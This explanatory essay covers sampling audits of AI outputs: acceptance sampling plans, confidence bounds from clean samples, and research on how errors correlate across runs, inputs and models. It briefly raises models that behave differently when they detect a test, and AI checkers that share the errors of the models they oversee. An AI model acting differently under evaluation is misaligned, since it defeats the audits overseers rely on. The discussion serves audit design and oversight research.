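# Correlated errors in AI outputs and what they do to sampling audits

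## What does a sampling audit of AI outputs assume?

A sampling audit checks some of a system's outputs in order to judge the rest. Factories inspect parts this way, and organisations can do the same with AI-generated code, replies to customers and facts extracted from documents. The auditor draws a sample, a checker (a person or another model) decides whether each sampled output is correct, and the auditor uses the number of errors to estimate how many there are among the unchecked outputs. An error here is any output that a correct check would reject, which the quality-control literature calls a "defect". The usual formulas assume that errors occur independently and at a constant rate. AI systems may not fit these assumptions, because a single flaw in a model can cause errors in thousands of outputs.

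Organisations audit samples of AI outputs because checking every output takes too much time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set the goal of doubling their output with AI tools. The volume of pull requests (code changes submitted for approval) grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5 times, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. An organisation in that position can let the unreviewed share grow, or it can have people review a random sample and draw conclusions about the rest from it.

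### How a sampling plan works

Sampling audits go back to the American telephone industry of the 1920s. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Dodge and Romig (1929) looked for the smallest amount of inspection that would still protect the buyer from bad batches. Their simplest scheme, the single sampling plan, has three numbers. The lot size N is the number of outputs the audit decides about, such as one day's answers from a customer-service model. The sample size n is the number of outputs the auditor checks. The acceptance number c is the largest number of errors in the sample at which the auditor still accepts the lot. If the sample contains more than c errors, the auditor checks the rest of the lot.

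The chance that a lot passes follows from counting. Suppose that D of the N outputs are wrong. Every possible sample of n outputs is equally likely, and the auditor accepts the lot whenever the sample holds 0, 1, 2 and so on up to c errors. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the probability of acceptance is

P(accept) = sum over i from 0 to c of C(D, i) × C(N − D, n − i) / C(N, n).

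Statisticians call this the hypergeometric distribution. A plot of P(accept) against the lot's true error rate, D/N, is the plan's operating characteristic curve. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* works through a plan with N = 1,000, n = 134 and c = 3, for which the formula gives these points on the curve:

| Wrong outputs in the lot of 1,000 | Probability that the lot passes |
|---|---|
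| 10 (1%) | 96.6% |
| 20 (2%) | 72.5% |
| 30 (3%) | 41.2% |
| 40 (4%) | 19.2% |
| 50 (5%) | 7.8% |

Suppose the parties regard 1% wrong as acceptable and 5% as intolerable. The producer's risk is the chance that an acceptable lot fails, here 3.4%. The consumer's risk is the chance that an intolerable lot passes, here 7.8%. By custom, the producer's risk should stay under about 5% and the consumer's risk under about 10%. *On Designing Single Sampling Inspection Plans* (Grubbs, 1949) gives tables for finding the smallest sample that meets such a pair of targets. The plan discriminates poorly for error rates between 1% and 5%. For example, a lot with 3% wrong passes about 40% of the time.

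Many pairs of n and c give the same consumer's risk but require different amounts of inspection. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) compares seven plans for lots of 1,000 pieces, with a tolerance of 3%, a consumer's risk of 10% and a normal defect rate of 0.45% for the producer. Checking 75 pieces and permitting no defects gives the required protection, but 28.7% of normal lots then fail and need full inspection, which brings the average to 340 pieces inspected per lot. With 170 checks and two permitted defects, only 4.2% of normal lots fail and the average drops to 205.

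### What a clean sample shows

In Dodge and Romig's scheme, the number of defects in the sample triggers an action, and they said explicitly that they did not use it to estimate the quality of the lot. Many auditors still want an estimate, especially when the sample contains no errors. The standard method in that case is the rule of three.

Suppose each output is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. Then the probability that n checks all come back clean is (1 − p)^n. This equals 0.05 when n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. At any higher error rate, a clean run would have less than a 5% chance of happening, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the error rate. After 300 clean checks the bound is 1% (0.99% without the approximation), which is the basis for a claim of "below 1%".

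Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the formula to surgeons who reported series of operations without complications. They credited it to the statistician Hanley and limited it to samples of more than 30. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied it to tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful answers from a model. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, the harm rate is below 0.57%, provided the trials are approximately independent. The same result is much weaker evidence against a rate of 0.1%, because a model with that rate would still produce no harmful answers in 59.4% of such tests.

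The 95% means that if the true error rate were at the bound, a clean run would occur only 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the rate lies below the bound. To get that probability, the auditor needs a prior, a statement of how likely the various error rates were before any checking. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for a prior that reflects what people already know, because upper bounds chosen out of caution can backfire in later calculations. An organisation that budgets for a 1% error rate, when it has good reason to expect one in ten thousand, may pay for safeguards it does not need.

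### One lot, or the process behind it

"The error rate" can mean the share of wrong answers among the 1,000 that a model gave yesterday, a fixed number that a full check would reveal, or the model's tendency to err, which also applies to the answers it will give tomorrow. *Types of Sampling Plans*, a page of SAS software documentation, gives the quality-control terms for sampling in each case. In Type A sampling, the sample represents one finite lot, and the hypergeometric formula applies. In Type B sampling, it represents a series of lots or the process that makes them, and the binomial formula applies, with every output having the same probability p of being wrong.

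Sampling audits often give similar results for a fixed lot and for the process that produced it. Suppose an audit checks 134 outputs and permits three errors. A lot of 1,000 with exactly 50 wrong outputs passes 7.8% of the time, while a lot from a process with a 5% error rate passes 9.3% of the time. If an audit instead checks 300 outputs from a lot of 1,000 and finds no errors, it supports, at 95% confidence, the claim that at most eight outputs in the lot are wrong. For the process, the same 300 checks support an error rate below 1%.

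The two judgements differ much more in what they require. Dodge and Romig calculated the consumer's risk for a finite lot because they wanted a guarantee that held without any knowledge of the producer's performance. They used the producer's normal defect rate, and an imagined infinite supply of product, only to work out which plan would be cheapest. If the producer's quality collapsed, inspection costs would rise but the buyer would still be protected. Because the guarantee assumes nothing about the producer, it limits only the chance that a bad lot passes. It doesn't limit the share of accepted lots that are bad, which depends on how many bad lots arrive. If every lot were 5% wrong, for example, every accepted lot would be 5% wrong too.

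The lot in a Type A judgement also includes the sample. *Plans for acceptance sampling by attributes when observations are destructive* (2025) points out that the international standard ISO 2859-2 limits the risk for the whole lot but not for the part that remains after inspection destroys the sample. Checking an AI output does not destroy it, but checkers normally correct the errors they find, so users encounter only the rest. If a lot of 1,000 outputs has 50 errors and three of them are among the 134 checked, the lot passes and 47 errors remain among the 866 unchecked outputs, a rate of 5.4%.

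### Five assumptions

Random selection means that every output in the lot has the same chance of entering the sample, as if someone had numbered chips to match the outputs, mixed them in a bowl and drawn n of them (the illustration is from the 1941 tables). The first hundred answers of the morning are not a random sample, and neither are the answers that customers complained about. The sample must also come from the outputs the auditor wants to assess. Kaur compared two widely used collections of test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. A clean result on such a collection sets no limit on the error rate in real use unless the auditor can link the two. *ASSERT* (2026), which describes a pipeline that generates and scores test conversations, also makes the point that more transcripts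 narrow the uncertainty only about the test's own population.

Errors are independent when learning that one output is wrong doesn't change the probability that another is wrong. The derivation of the rule of three assumes independence when it multiplies (1 − p) by itself n times, though a random draw from a finished lot doesn't require that assumption. The usual measure of departure from independence is the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the correlation between the errors of two outputs in the same group. Suppose 1,000 question templates have two answers each, and 200 of the 2,000 answers are wrong, a rate of 10%. If errors are independent, both answers will be wrong for about ten templates, and ρ is 0. If wrong answers always come in pairs, both will be wrong for 100 templates, and ρ is 1. If 55 templates have two wrong answers and 90 have one, ρ is 0.5, and an answer whose partner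 is wrong has a 55% chance of being wrong itself. Even at ρ = 0.1, that chance is 19%, almost double the overall rate.

Kaur found some evidence of this in the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. The testers gave the model 328 adversarial prompts and sampled five responses to each. Four prompts led to a harmful response, and for one of those, about half the responses were harmful, so much of the risk clearly came from the prompt itself.

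A stationary process has an error rate that does not change over time. The 1941 tables call its output "uniform product", and Dodge and Romig did not expect any factory to deliver it indefinitely, because people or machines would sometimes fail and quality could slip "gradually or suddenly". Software changes faster than most factories. During the period that He and colleagues studied, three new versions of the Claude models available to the developers came out between September 2025 and February 2026, and the usage logs did not record which version anyone was using. An audit from August 2025 would have covered a version that many of the developers later replaced.

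A sampling audit assumes a correct checker, one that never passes a wrong output or fails a right one. Dodge and Romig explicitly assumed the first half, that inspection "never overlooks a defect". *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI on the workflows of regulated firms, reports an example where both halves failed. An answer key recorded that a case met a statutory threshold when its figures fell below every such threshold. Two models were marked wrong for answering correctly, and a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. Every verification step passed, and the researchers found the fault only because a result looked implausible. The assumption matters more as organisations hand checking to machines. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

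If harm is additive, ten errors do about ten times the damage of one, so the error rate is a fair measure of the total damage. This assumption suits the setting in which the method arose, where it was often cheaper to let a few faulty parts through to a later stage than to inspect them all. Dodge and Romig themselves held that sampling might not be suitable for characteristics of vital importance where full inspection was feasible. The assumption fails when one error can be ruinous, such as a wrong drug dose in one of a thousand letters to patients. It also fails when errors compound. If ten programs share a security hole, one attacker who finds it can enter all ten.

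### Errors with a shared cause

A systematic error is one that a shared cause produces, so that it recurs whenever that cause is present. It can take three patterns.

The cause of an error may affect every output. For example, a model that drafts letters with an outdated legal notice at the foot gets every letter wrong, whatever the letter is about.

Errors may be concentrated in one kind of input. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) examined a language-model pipeline that reads clinical notes and extracts facts about patients' circumstances, such as housing or substance use, in 28 categories. The pipeline agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%.

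A fault may also affect only one period. An update can introduce a fault that lasts until someone notices it and reverses the change. The patterns can combine, as when an update makes a model's answers worse in only one language.

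## Does a random sample need errors to be independent?

An auditor who draws a random sample from a finished lot does not need the errors in it to be independent. Once the lot exists, the number of wrong outputs is fixed, and only the draw is random. A shared cause, such as an update that spoils one hour's answers, affects how many outputs are wrong and where they sit in the lot, but a random sample is equally likely to include any output. Independence would make the audit less useful, because if errors occurred independently at a rate the auditor already knew, checking some outputs would reveal nothing about the others.

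### Scattered errors and errors in a run

Take a lot of 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong, and a random sample of 150. The sample misses every error if all 150 of its members come from the 9,800 correct outputs. By the hypergeometric formula, the probability of this is

P(no errors) = C(9,800, 150) / C(10,000, 150) ≈ 4.7%.

This formula doesn't include the position of the wrong outputs. They may be spread out, with one in every fifty, or all fall between two and three in the afternoon, when someone tried a new setting and then reversed it. Either way, there are 9,800 correct outputs and the same number of ways to pick 150 of them. The chances of finding exactly one error, or exactly two, also depend only on the total number of errors, so the operating characteristic curve is the same for both lots.

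The result changes if the auditor checks 150 consecutive outputs from a random starting point. Suppose the errors form one run of 200 in the middle of the lot. Only 349 of the 9,851 possible blocks overlap the run, so the auditor finds no errors 96.5% of the time. Those 349 blocks contain 86 errors on average. The average over all blocks is about three errors, the same as for a random sample, but almost no block has a count close to that. If the 200 errors are instead scattered at random, a block misses them all 4.7% of the time, as a random sample does. A block is therefore reliable only when the errors are scattered, and the auditor cannot know beforehand whether they are.

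Checking every fiftieth output in a batch of 10,000 takes 200 checks and always finds exactly four errors in a run of 200 consecutive errors. But if the errors instead come from one faulty template that produces every fiftieth output, a sample with a random starting point consists entirely of errors one time in fifty and contains none otherwise. Selecting outputs at random does not require the auditor to guess the pattern of errors.

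Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, separate what the checks establish from what the random draw adds. They treat a model's outputs as a fixed population, each one correct or not. If an auditor finds 150 clean outputs among 10,000 and knows nothing about how anyone selected them, the lot's error rate could still be anything from 0% to 98.5%. Random selection makes most of that range implausible. For a simple random sample of n outputs, their bound (from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average strays from its expected value) becomes

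P(sample rate and lot rate differ by ε or more) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²).

By this bound, if you check 738 randomly chosen items, the sample's error rate will be within five percentage points of the lot's at least 95% of the time, whatever the lot's size and however its errors are arranged. The bound is cautious, since the usual normal approximation gives about 385 checks even in the worst case, where half the lot is wrong.

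Choi and colleagues tried the method on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test for language models, for which they had all the correct answers. They grouped the questions by the model's stated confidence and sampled at random within each group. They drew 5,000 samples at each of five sizes and compared the estimates with the full results. For GPT-5.5, which answered 80.54% correctly, the estimates showed almost no bias at any size, and errors of more than five points were less frequent than the bound allowed. The researchers did not need to know whether the model's mistakes on different questions were related.

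Lot size also matters less than people tend to expect. Under a plan in the textbook *Statistical Quality Control* that checks 20 items and permits no defects, a lot that is 5% defective passes 35.5% of the time if it holds 1,000 items and 35.8% if it is infinitely large. The textbook warns against the old practice of checking a fixed percentage of each lot. With a 10% sample and no permitted defects, a lot that is 4% defective passes 81% of the time if it has 50 items, but less than 2% of the time if it has 1,000. *Optimal acceptance sampling for modules F and F1* (2019), on European rules for measuring instruments, finds that the smallest sample allowed when no defects are permitted stops growing at 42 items once the lot reaches 3,064.

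*IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes random audits to catch a provider that departs from the agreed way of running a language model. In its example, a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the test recognises only 1% of the cheating. Auditing about 3,000 requests then gives a 95% chance of catching the provider, even if the service handles billions of requests a day. The calculation multiplies probabilities as though each audited request were an independent trial. This is harmless for a random sample of finished requests, because the recognisable cases make up 0.1% of the total however they cluster.

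### When the sample reveals nothing about the rest

So far the lot has had a given number of errors, wherever they came from. A theorem that the statistician Alexander Mood published in 1943 concerns the process that produced them. Suppose that each of the N outputs is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and that the auditor knows p. Let x be the number of errors in a random sample of n outputs and y the number among the N − n outputs that remain. The total, x + y, follows the binomial distribution, and given that total, x follows the hypergeometric distribution. Multiplying the two gives

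P(x, y) = C(N, x+y) p^(x+y) (1−p)^(N−x−y) × C(x+y, x) C(N−x−y, n−x) / C(N, n).

Written out in factorials, the four counting terms reduce to C(n, x) × C(N−n, y). Therefore

P(x, y) = [C(n, x) p^x (1−p)^(n−x)] × [C(N−n, y) p^y (1−p)^(N−n−y)].

One bracket contains only x and the other only y, so x and y are independent. Whatever the auditor finds in the sample, the expected number of errors in the remainder is (N − n) × p. If the error rate is known to be 1% and the auditor samples 200 outputs from a lot of 10,000, the auditor should expect 98 errors among the 9,800 unchecked outputs, whether the sample contains no errors or six.

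When a process makes defective items at random and at a constant rate, a sampling plan rejects lots by chance. *Statistical Quality Control* gives the example of a process that makes 4% defective items, with lots of 50, samples of five and no permitted defects. The plan rejects 18.5% of the lots, and the accepted lots are 3.6% defective. This small improvement comes only from the five items that the inspector has checked and found good. The other 45 are 4% defective on average, whether the lot is accepted or rejected. Case and Keats, two industrial engineers, compared the sample with the rest of the lot under five assumptions about how lots vary and concluded that sampling is "useless and inappropriate" under this one.

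The theorem is consistent with the guarantee for a finished lot because the two assume different auditors. The guarantee is for an auditor who knows nothing about the process, while the theorem is about one who knows the process's error rate exactly and so has nothing left to learn from a sample. Puntel's 1995 thesis, *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden*, omits the condition that the rate is known and reports the theorem as a general claim that defects in a sample are independent of defects in the rest of the lot. If the rate is constant but unknown, every error in the sample raises the auditor's estimate of the rate, and so of the errors in the remainder.

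According to Puntel, W. Edwards Deming, a leading critic of mass inspection, used Mood's theorem in a 1950 book to argue against sampling. His rule compares the error rate p with the cost of checking one item divided by the cost of letting a bad one through. The buyer should check nothing if p is below this ratio and everything if p is above it. For example, if checking a reply costs $2 and a wrong reply costs $500, the ratio is 0.4%. An organisation with a steady error rate of 1% should then check every reply, and one with a steady rate of 0.2% should check none.

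Puntel gave several reasons why the rule seldom works in practice. Someone has to inspect a fairly large sample to learn p, and has to repeat this because p may change. Analysts who count slightly different costs can reach opposite answers. Control charts, which plot the results of successive samples so that a factory notices when a process changes, also depend on sampling, so an argument from Mood's theorem would count against them too. I think the argument fails because control charts and lot inspection are both meant for times when the rate is no longer what everyone believed it was.

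Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing costs. He considered a producer whose process normally holds steady at an average better than the tolerance, as in Dodge and Romig's model. If that were always so, he wrote, "all lots should be accepted without inspection". Inspection is needed because the process eventually goes wrong and produces poor lots, which Hald called outliers, until someone notices and repairs it. The limit on the consumer's risk protects against outliers, at the cost of sampling every lot and rejecting some normal ones. For an AI system, an outlier might be a day's answers after a faulty update.

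Hamaker (1980), in *Seeing myself as a Shewhart Medalist*, rejected the economic approach altogether. He said that economic theories almost always assume that production follows a stable distribution, to which the inspector can fit a sampling plan. He thought that producers instead adapt to the plan, because rejected lots cause trouble and may lose them market share. In his view, sampling served mainly to encourage good lots and only secondarily to find bad ones. Puntel also expected the indirect effects of sampling to outweigh the direct ones. The incentive to supply good lots can influence a supplier of AI services whose customer may refuse a lot. It is weaker when an organisation audits its own use of a model bought from someone else, because the model's developer then loses nothing when a lot is rejected.

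### Lots that differ in quality

In Hald's experience, the quality of normal lots varies, and a beta-binomial distribution usually describes it well. In this model each lot has its own error rate, drawn from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, a and b. Given that rate, the errors in the lot are independent. Göb, Uhlig and Colson (2024), in *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012*, use the same model and suggest setting a = 1 when error rates are low, so that the average rate alone determines b. With Beta(1, 99), for example, the average rate is 1%, half the lots have a rate below 0.7%, and about 5% have a rate above 3%.

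The probability of finding x errors in n checks is proportional to p^x (1−p)^(n−x). Multiplying this by the beta curve, which is proportional to p^(a−1) (1−p)^(b−1), gives the updated distribution, another beta curve with parameters a + x and b + n − x. The expected error rate of the unchecked outputs is therefore (a + x) / (a + b + n). With Beta(1, 99) and 200 checks, this is (1 + x) / 300. The table compares this expected rate with that of a process whose rate is always 1%.

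| Errors in 200 checks | Expected rate in the remainder, rate always 1% | Expected rate in the remainder, Beta(1, 99) | Chance that the lot's rate is above 3%, Beta(1, 99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.33% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.00% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 1% | 1.67% | 5.3% |
| 6 | 1% | 2.33% | 20.5% |

The last column shows the kind of figure Göb and colleagues want auditors to report. The consumer's risk helps to design a plan, but after checking the sample, the auditor knows how many errors it contained but not the lot's error rate. The auditor then needs the probability that the lot is bad given that number of errors.

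The correlation behind these differences is very small. In the beta-binomial model, the intraclass correlation between two outputs from the same lot is ρ = 1/(a + b + 1), which is 1/101 here, or about 0.01. An output has a 1% chance of being wrong, which rises to about 2% if another output from the same lot is wrong. The expected error rate in the remainder is still seven times as high after six errors in the sample as after none, because the sample combines weak evidence from 200 outputs.

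The link between correlation and information holds beyond the beta-binomial model. The number of errors in the sample is a sum over n outputs, and the number in the remainder is a sum over N − n outputs, so n × (N − n) pairs connect the two. If ρ is the average correlation over all pairs in the lot and p the average error rate, then for a random sample

Cov(x, y) = n × (N − n) × ρ × p × (1 − p).

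When errors are independent, ρ and the covariance are both 0, consistent with Mood's theorem. When outputs in a lot share causes of error, ρ is positive, and more errors in the sample suggest more errors in the rest. The covariance can also be negative. If every lot of 10,000 contained exactly 200 errors, each error in the sample would leave one fewer in the remainder. So an auditor who already knows the long-run average learns about the rest of a lot from a sample only if errors are correlated.

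Past audits can show which model fits. If the error rate is always 1%, 13.4% of samples of 200 contain no errors and 1.6% contain six or more. If the rate varies from lot to lot according to Beta(1, 99), those figures are 33.1% and 8.7%. Göb and colleagues recommend estimating a and b from past audits, or from experts' judgements where good records don't exist. The estimate will not cover outliers, which Hald deliberately left out of the beta-binomial description. A new fault can produce a lot unlike any in the records, and an auditor who relies only on the updated average may then be too confident, although the hypergeometric guarantee still applies to that lot.

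Varying quality also changes how much checking is worthwhile. In Hald's analysis of plans that limit the consumer's risk, the cheapest sample size grows roughly with the logarithm of the lot size when the process is steady, and with the lot size to the power of two-thirds when quality varies across the tolerance. He also compared Dodge and Romig's plans with the cheapest possible plan in an example where 5% of lots exceeded the tolerance, measuring a plan's efficiency as the lowest achievable avoidable cost divided by the plan's avoidable cost. With a tolerance of 5%, his figures imply that their plans were at least 94% efficient for lots of 200 to 4,000 items, falling to 81% for lots of 40,000. Dodge and Romig's tables worked well partly because factory lots were not very large, and a day's output from an AI system can easily be larger.

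Even when a sample is informative, inspecting it is not always worthwhile. Hald also considered a producer who cares only about average quality over many lots, because the lots are mixed in a common storeroom. If the average is good enough, the producer should accept all normal output, however many poor lots it includes, and inspect only for outliers. The same might apply to AI-generated product descriptions that all go into one large catalogue, but not to a lot that goes to a single client.

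### Where independence and stability matter

A random sample supports conclusions only about the lot it was drawn from. In the Beta(1, 99) example, six errors among 200 checks raise the expected rate in the rest of today's lot to 2.33%. If each day's rate is drawn independently from the same distribution, the expected rate for tomorrow is still 1%. If today's errors come from a lasting fault, tomorrow's rate will match today's unless an overnight update changes it. Today's sample can't show which case holds. To judge future outputs, the auditor needs samples from many days and some reason to think the system will stay the same.

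Dependence also matters when an auditor checks a process output by output. *Compound Poisson and signed compound Poisson approximations to the Markov binomial law* (2010) notes that standard sampling plans treat items as independent, although successive items from a running process are dependent. Researchers have modified these plans with a Markov model, in which each item's quality depends on that of the item before it. If errors tend to follow errors, ten clean outputs in a row are weaker evidence of a low error rate than ten from different days.

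Samples often come in clusters because clusters are easier to check. An auditor might pick 15 conversations at random and read ten answers in each, since reading an answer means reading what led up to it. The result is a random sample of 15 conversations rather than of 150 answers. If errors within a conversation tend to occur together, the estimate is less precise than the number of answers suggests, by a factor called the design effect. The 150 consecutive outputs in the earlier example are an extreme case because they form a single cluster.

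Random selection also does not correct the checker's errors. Hamaker described a printer of cigarette packets that found 4.5% of its product defective over many thousands of items, while its customer found 36.2%. Between them they had 24 possible defects, and they used the same term for only two. The printer named defects after the stage of production where they arose, and the customer after the impression they would make on a smoker. Each could have drawn a random sample and still reported a figure that the other would have rejected. A checker of AI outputs may also make the same mistakes as the system it checks, and it will miss those errors however large the sample is.

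Finally, auditors should sample from outputs that the system has already produced in ordinary use, since a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

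## How often do AI errors repeat across runs, inputs and models?

How much an auditor can learn about one output by checking another depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. Researchers have measured this correlation by asking one model the same question many times, asking one model different questions, and asking many models the same question. Results on repeated questions matter to an organisation whose customers keep asking the same thing. Results on different questions matter to an auditor who reads several answers from one conversation or one day. Comparisons between models matter most when one model checks another.

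### The same question asked again

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 students in a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. A student drew 50 answers for each question and model. The 394 questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If 45 of the 50 answers were the same, the model's self-consistency on that question was 90%.

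On GPQA, such consistency was a poor sign that an answer was right, though people often take it as one. A result is counted as wrong in the table when the most common of the 50 answers was wrong.

| Model, on GPQA | Wrong, all results | Results with self-consistency of 80% or more | Wrong, among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% |
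| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 repeated its answers more than the smaller models did, but its highly consistent answers were barely more reliable than its answers overall. The rows for GPT-4.1 and the plain version of mini cover the same questions. The other two rows come from other students, whose questions were partly different.

If the 50 answers to each question form a group, these figures give a minimum for the intraclass correlation, ρ. When the most common answer has a share C, the variance of correctness within the group is at most C × (1 − C). GPT-4.1's average share was 0.89, so this variance averages at most 0.89 × 0.11, or about 0.10. Its most common answer was right on 48% of results, so between 37% and 59% of all its answers were right, and their total variance was at least 0.23. The rest of the variance is between questions, so ρ is at least 1 − 0.10/0.23, or about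 0.57. If one GPT-4.1 answer to a GPQA question was wrong, another answer to the same question had at least a 75% chance of being wrong too.

Ding's results were clustered, because each student contributed many of them and several students often ran the same question. Most of the paper's intervals therefore come from a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. Ding drew 53 students at random, with replacement, from the original 53, drew questions the same way within each chosen student, and recalculated the result. The interval is the middle 95% of 2,000 such recalculations. This method accounts for similarities among one student's results, but not for the effect of a hard question on several students at once, so Ding also ran a version that resampled questions. That version gives an interval of 40% to 56% for the 48% error rate. If the roughly 350 results behind that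 rate had been independent, the interval would have been about 43% to 53%.

The students may have shared code. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025. In a small check on newer models, Ding drew ten answers to each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 was at least 80% consistent on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those consistent answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model, the figure was 20%.

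### One model on different inputs

Rewording the instructions often leaves an error in place. The students wrote their own prompts, but on 28% of the GPQA questions they gave GPT-4.1, every student who tried the question got a consistent wrong answer. An average of 2.5 students ran each question under each setting, so "every student" often means two or three.

Other small changes had more effect. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content on only 56% of them, and mini's on only 35%. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, compared with 25% for an even spread. A preference like this causes errors on questions that have nothing in common except the position of the correct answer.

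Few researchers have tested whether one model's errors on separate questions are linked. Ali (2026, *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*) looked for groups of questions that a model tended to get right or wrong together, as it might if they all required the same knowledge and the model lacked it. Ali found no such structure within a single model when its answers were drawn independently. The structure appeared when all the questions in one pass through the test shared a random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices) or a few-shot prompt (worked examples placed before the question). An organisation that runs a batch with one seed or one set of examples may therefore link errors that would otherwise be separate.

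Ali's test concerns variation from one pass to the next, so a model could still be bad at a whole category of inputs on every pass, like the clinical pipeline with its weak categories.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates the effect of the question from the effect of the run. The small models gave rough numeric estimates, with no options to choose from. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.91. After subtracting the model's average for that question and run, the correlation was between −0.010 and 0.032, about what independent sampling would produce, so nearly all the dependence came from the question and the run. For one model, qwen3-8b, answers from the same run correlated at up to 0.65 after subtracting the question's average, because its runs used different versions of the prompt. This run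 effect explained at most 11% of the variance in errors, so the question mattered far more.

### Different models on the same question

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models by measuring how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the average was 60%, compared with a third if both models picked at random among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance. Every pair on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreed more often than chance would predict, as did 97.5% of the pairs on Helm.

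The measure uses only questions that both models got wrong, because two good models would otherwise look alike simply by both being right most of the time. It therefore doesn't show how often the two go wrong together, which is what ρ describes. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. If they fail independently, both are wrong on about ten. If they choose the same wrong option on all ten, Kim's measure is 100% although ρ is 0. If they instead fail on the same 100 questions but never choose the same option, the measure is 0% although ρ is 1. Checking the first model by comparing its answers with the second's would miss ten errors in the first case and none in the second.

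Kim and colleagues then used a regression to look for characteristics that go with high agreement. On the Hugging Face data, a shared company added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate, and a shared base architecture (the underlying model design) added 7.6. On Helm, a shared company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy had a larger effect. The regression gives an agreement rate of 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average.

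Models with no known shared origin can also make the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public link between them. The researchers also suggested that accurate models may prefer wrong options that are close to correct. Their measure treats all wrong options alike, so some of the higher agreement among more accurate models could come from the questions.

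Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for accuracy in a different way. They started from error consistency, an existing measure that counts how often two models are both right or both wrong and subtracts the overlap expected from their accuracies. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). But error consistency treats two different wrong answers as a match and ignores how confident each model was.

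Their own measure, called CAPA, fixes both problems. Its observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew one according to its own probabilities for the options. This is the average over questions of

sum over options o of p₁(o) × p₂(o).

For the agreement expected by chance, let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and let m be the number of options. If the models are independent and spread the rest of their probability evenly over the wrong options, they agree with probability

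a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) / (m − 1),

with 1/(m − 1) averaged over questions when their number of options varies. CAPA is then (observed − chance) / (1 − chance). A value of 0 means no more agreement than independent models would show, and 1 is the maximum. For example, two models that each give the right answer a probability of 0.8 on four-option questions would agree 65.3% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 75% of the time, CAPA is 0.28.

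Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with same-band models from other companies. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty seems to explain little of this trend, since similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest questions. The trend was steeper for models that had further training to follow instructions, possibly because companies use similar data for that training. A different architecture made less difference than the researchers had hoped. Falcon3 Mamba, which doesn't use the standard transformer design, was more similar to Falcon's own transformer than to transformers from Meta and Mistral. The models in this comparison had seven or eight billion parameters, and their CAPA values were low, from 0.01 to 0.17.

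Kim and colleagues reached the same conclusion about accuracy, but both papers used the Hugging Face leaderboard, so they are not fully independent evidence. Kim's results on HELM give the trend some separate support.

### Results on newer models

Tieman and Markou (*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, 2026) tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks, with each model answering each question five times. For every two models, they paired each answer from one with each answer from the other. Among pairings with at least one wrong answer, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. They compared this with the rate expected by chance, given the two models' error rates and how often wrong answers from the other 36 models coincided on that question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the excess averaged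 about 0.14.

That figure is modest partly because the baseline removes agreement that arises when every model tends to pick the same wrong option. The correction helps explain why two particular models agree, but an auditor shouldn't apply it when choosing a checker, because a checker that picks the same popular wrong option will miss the error however many other models would have picked it too.

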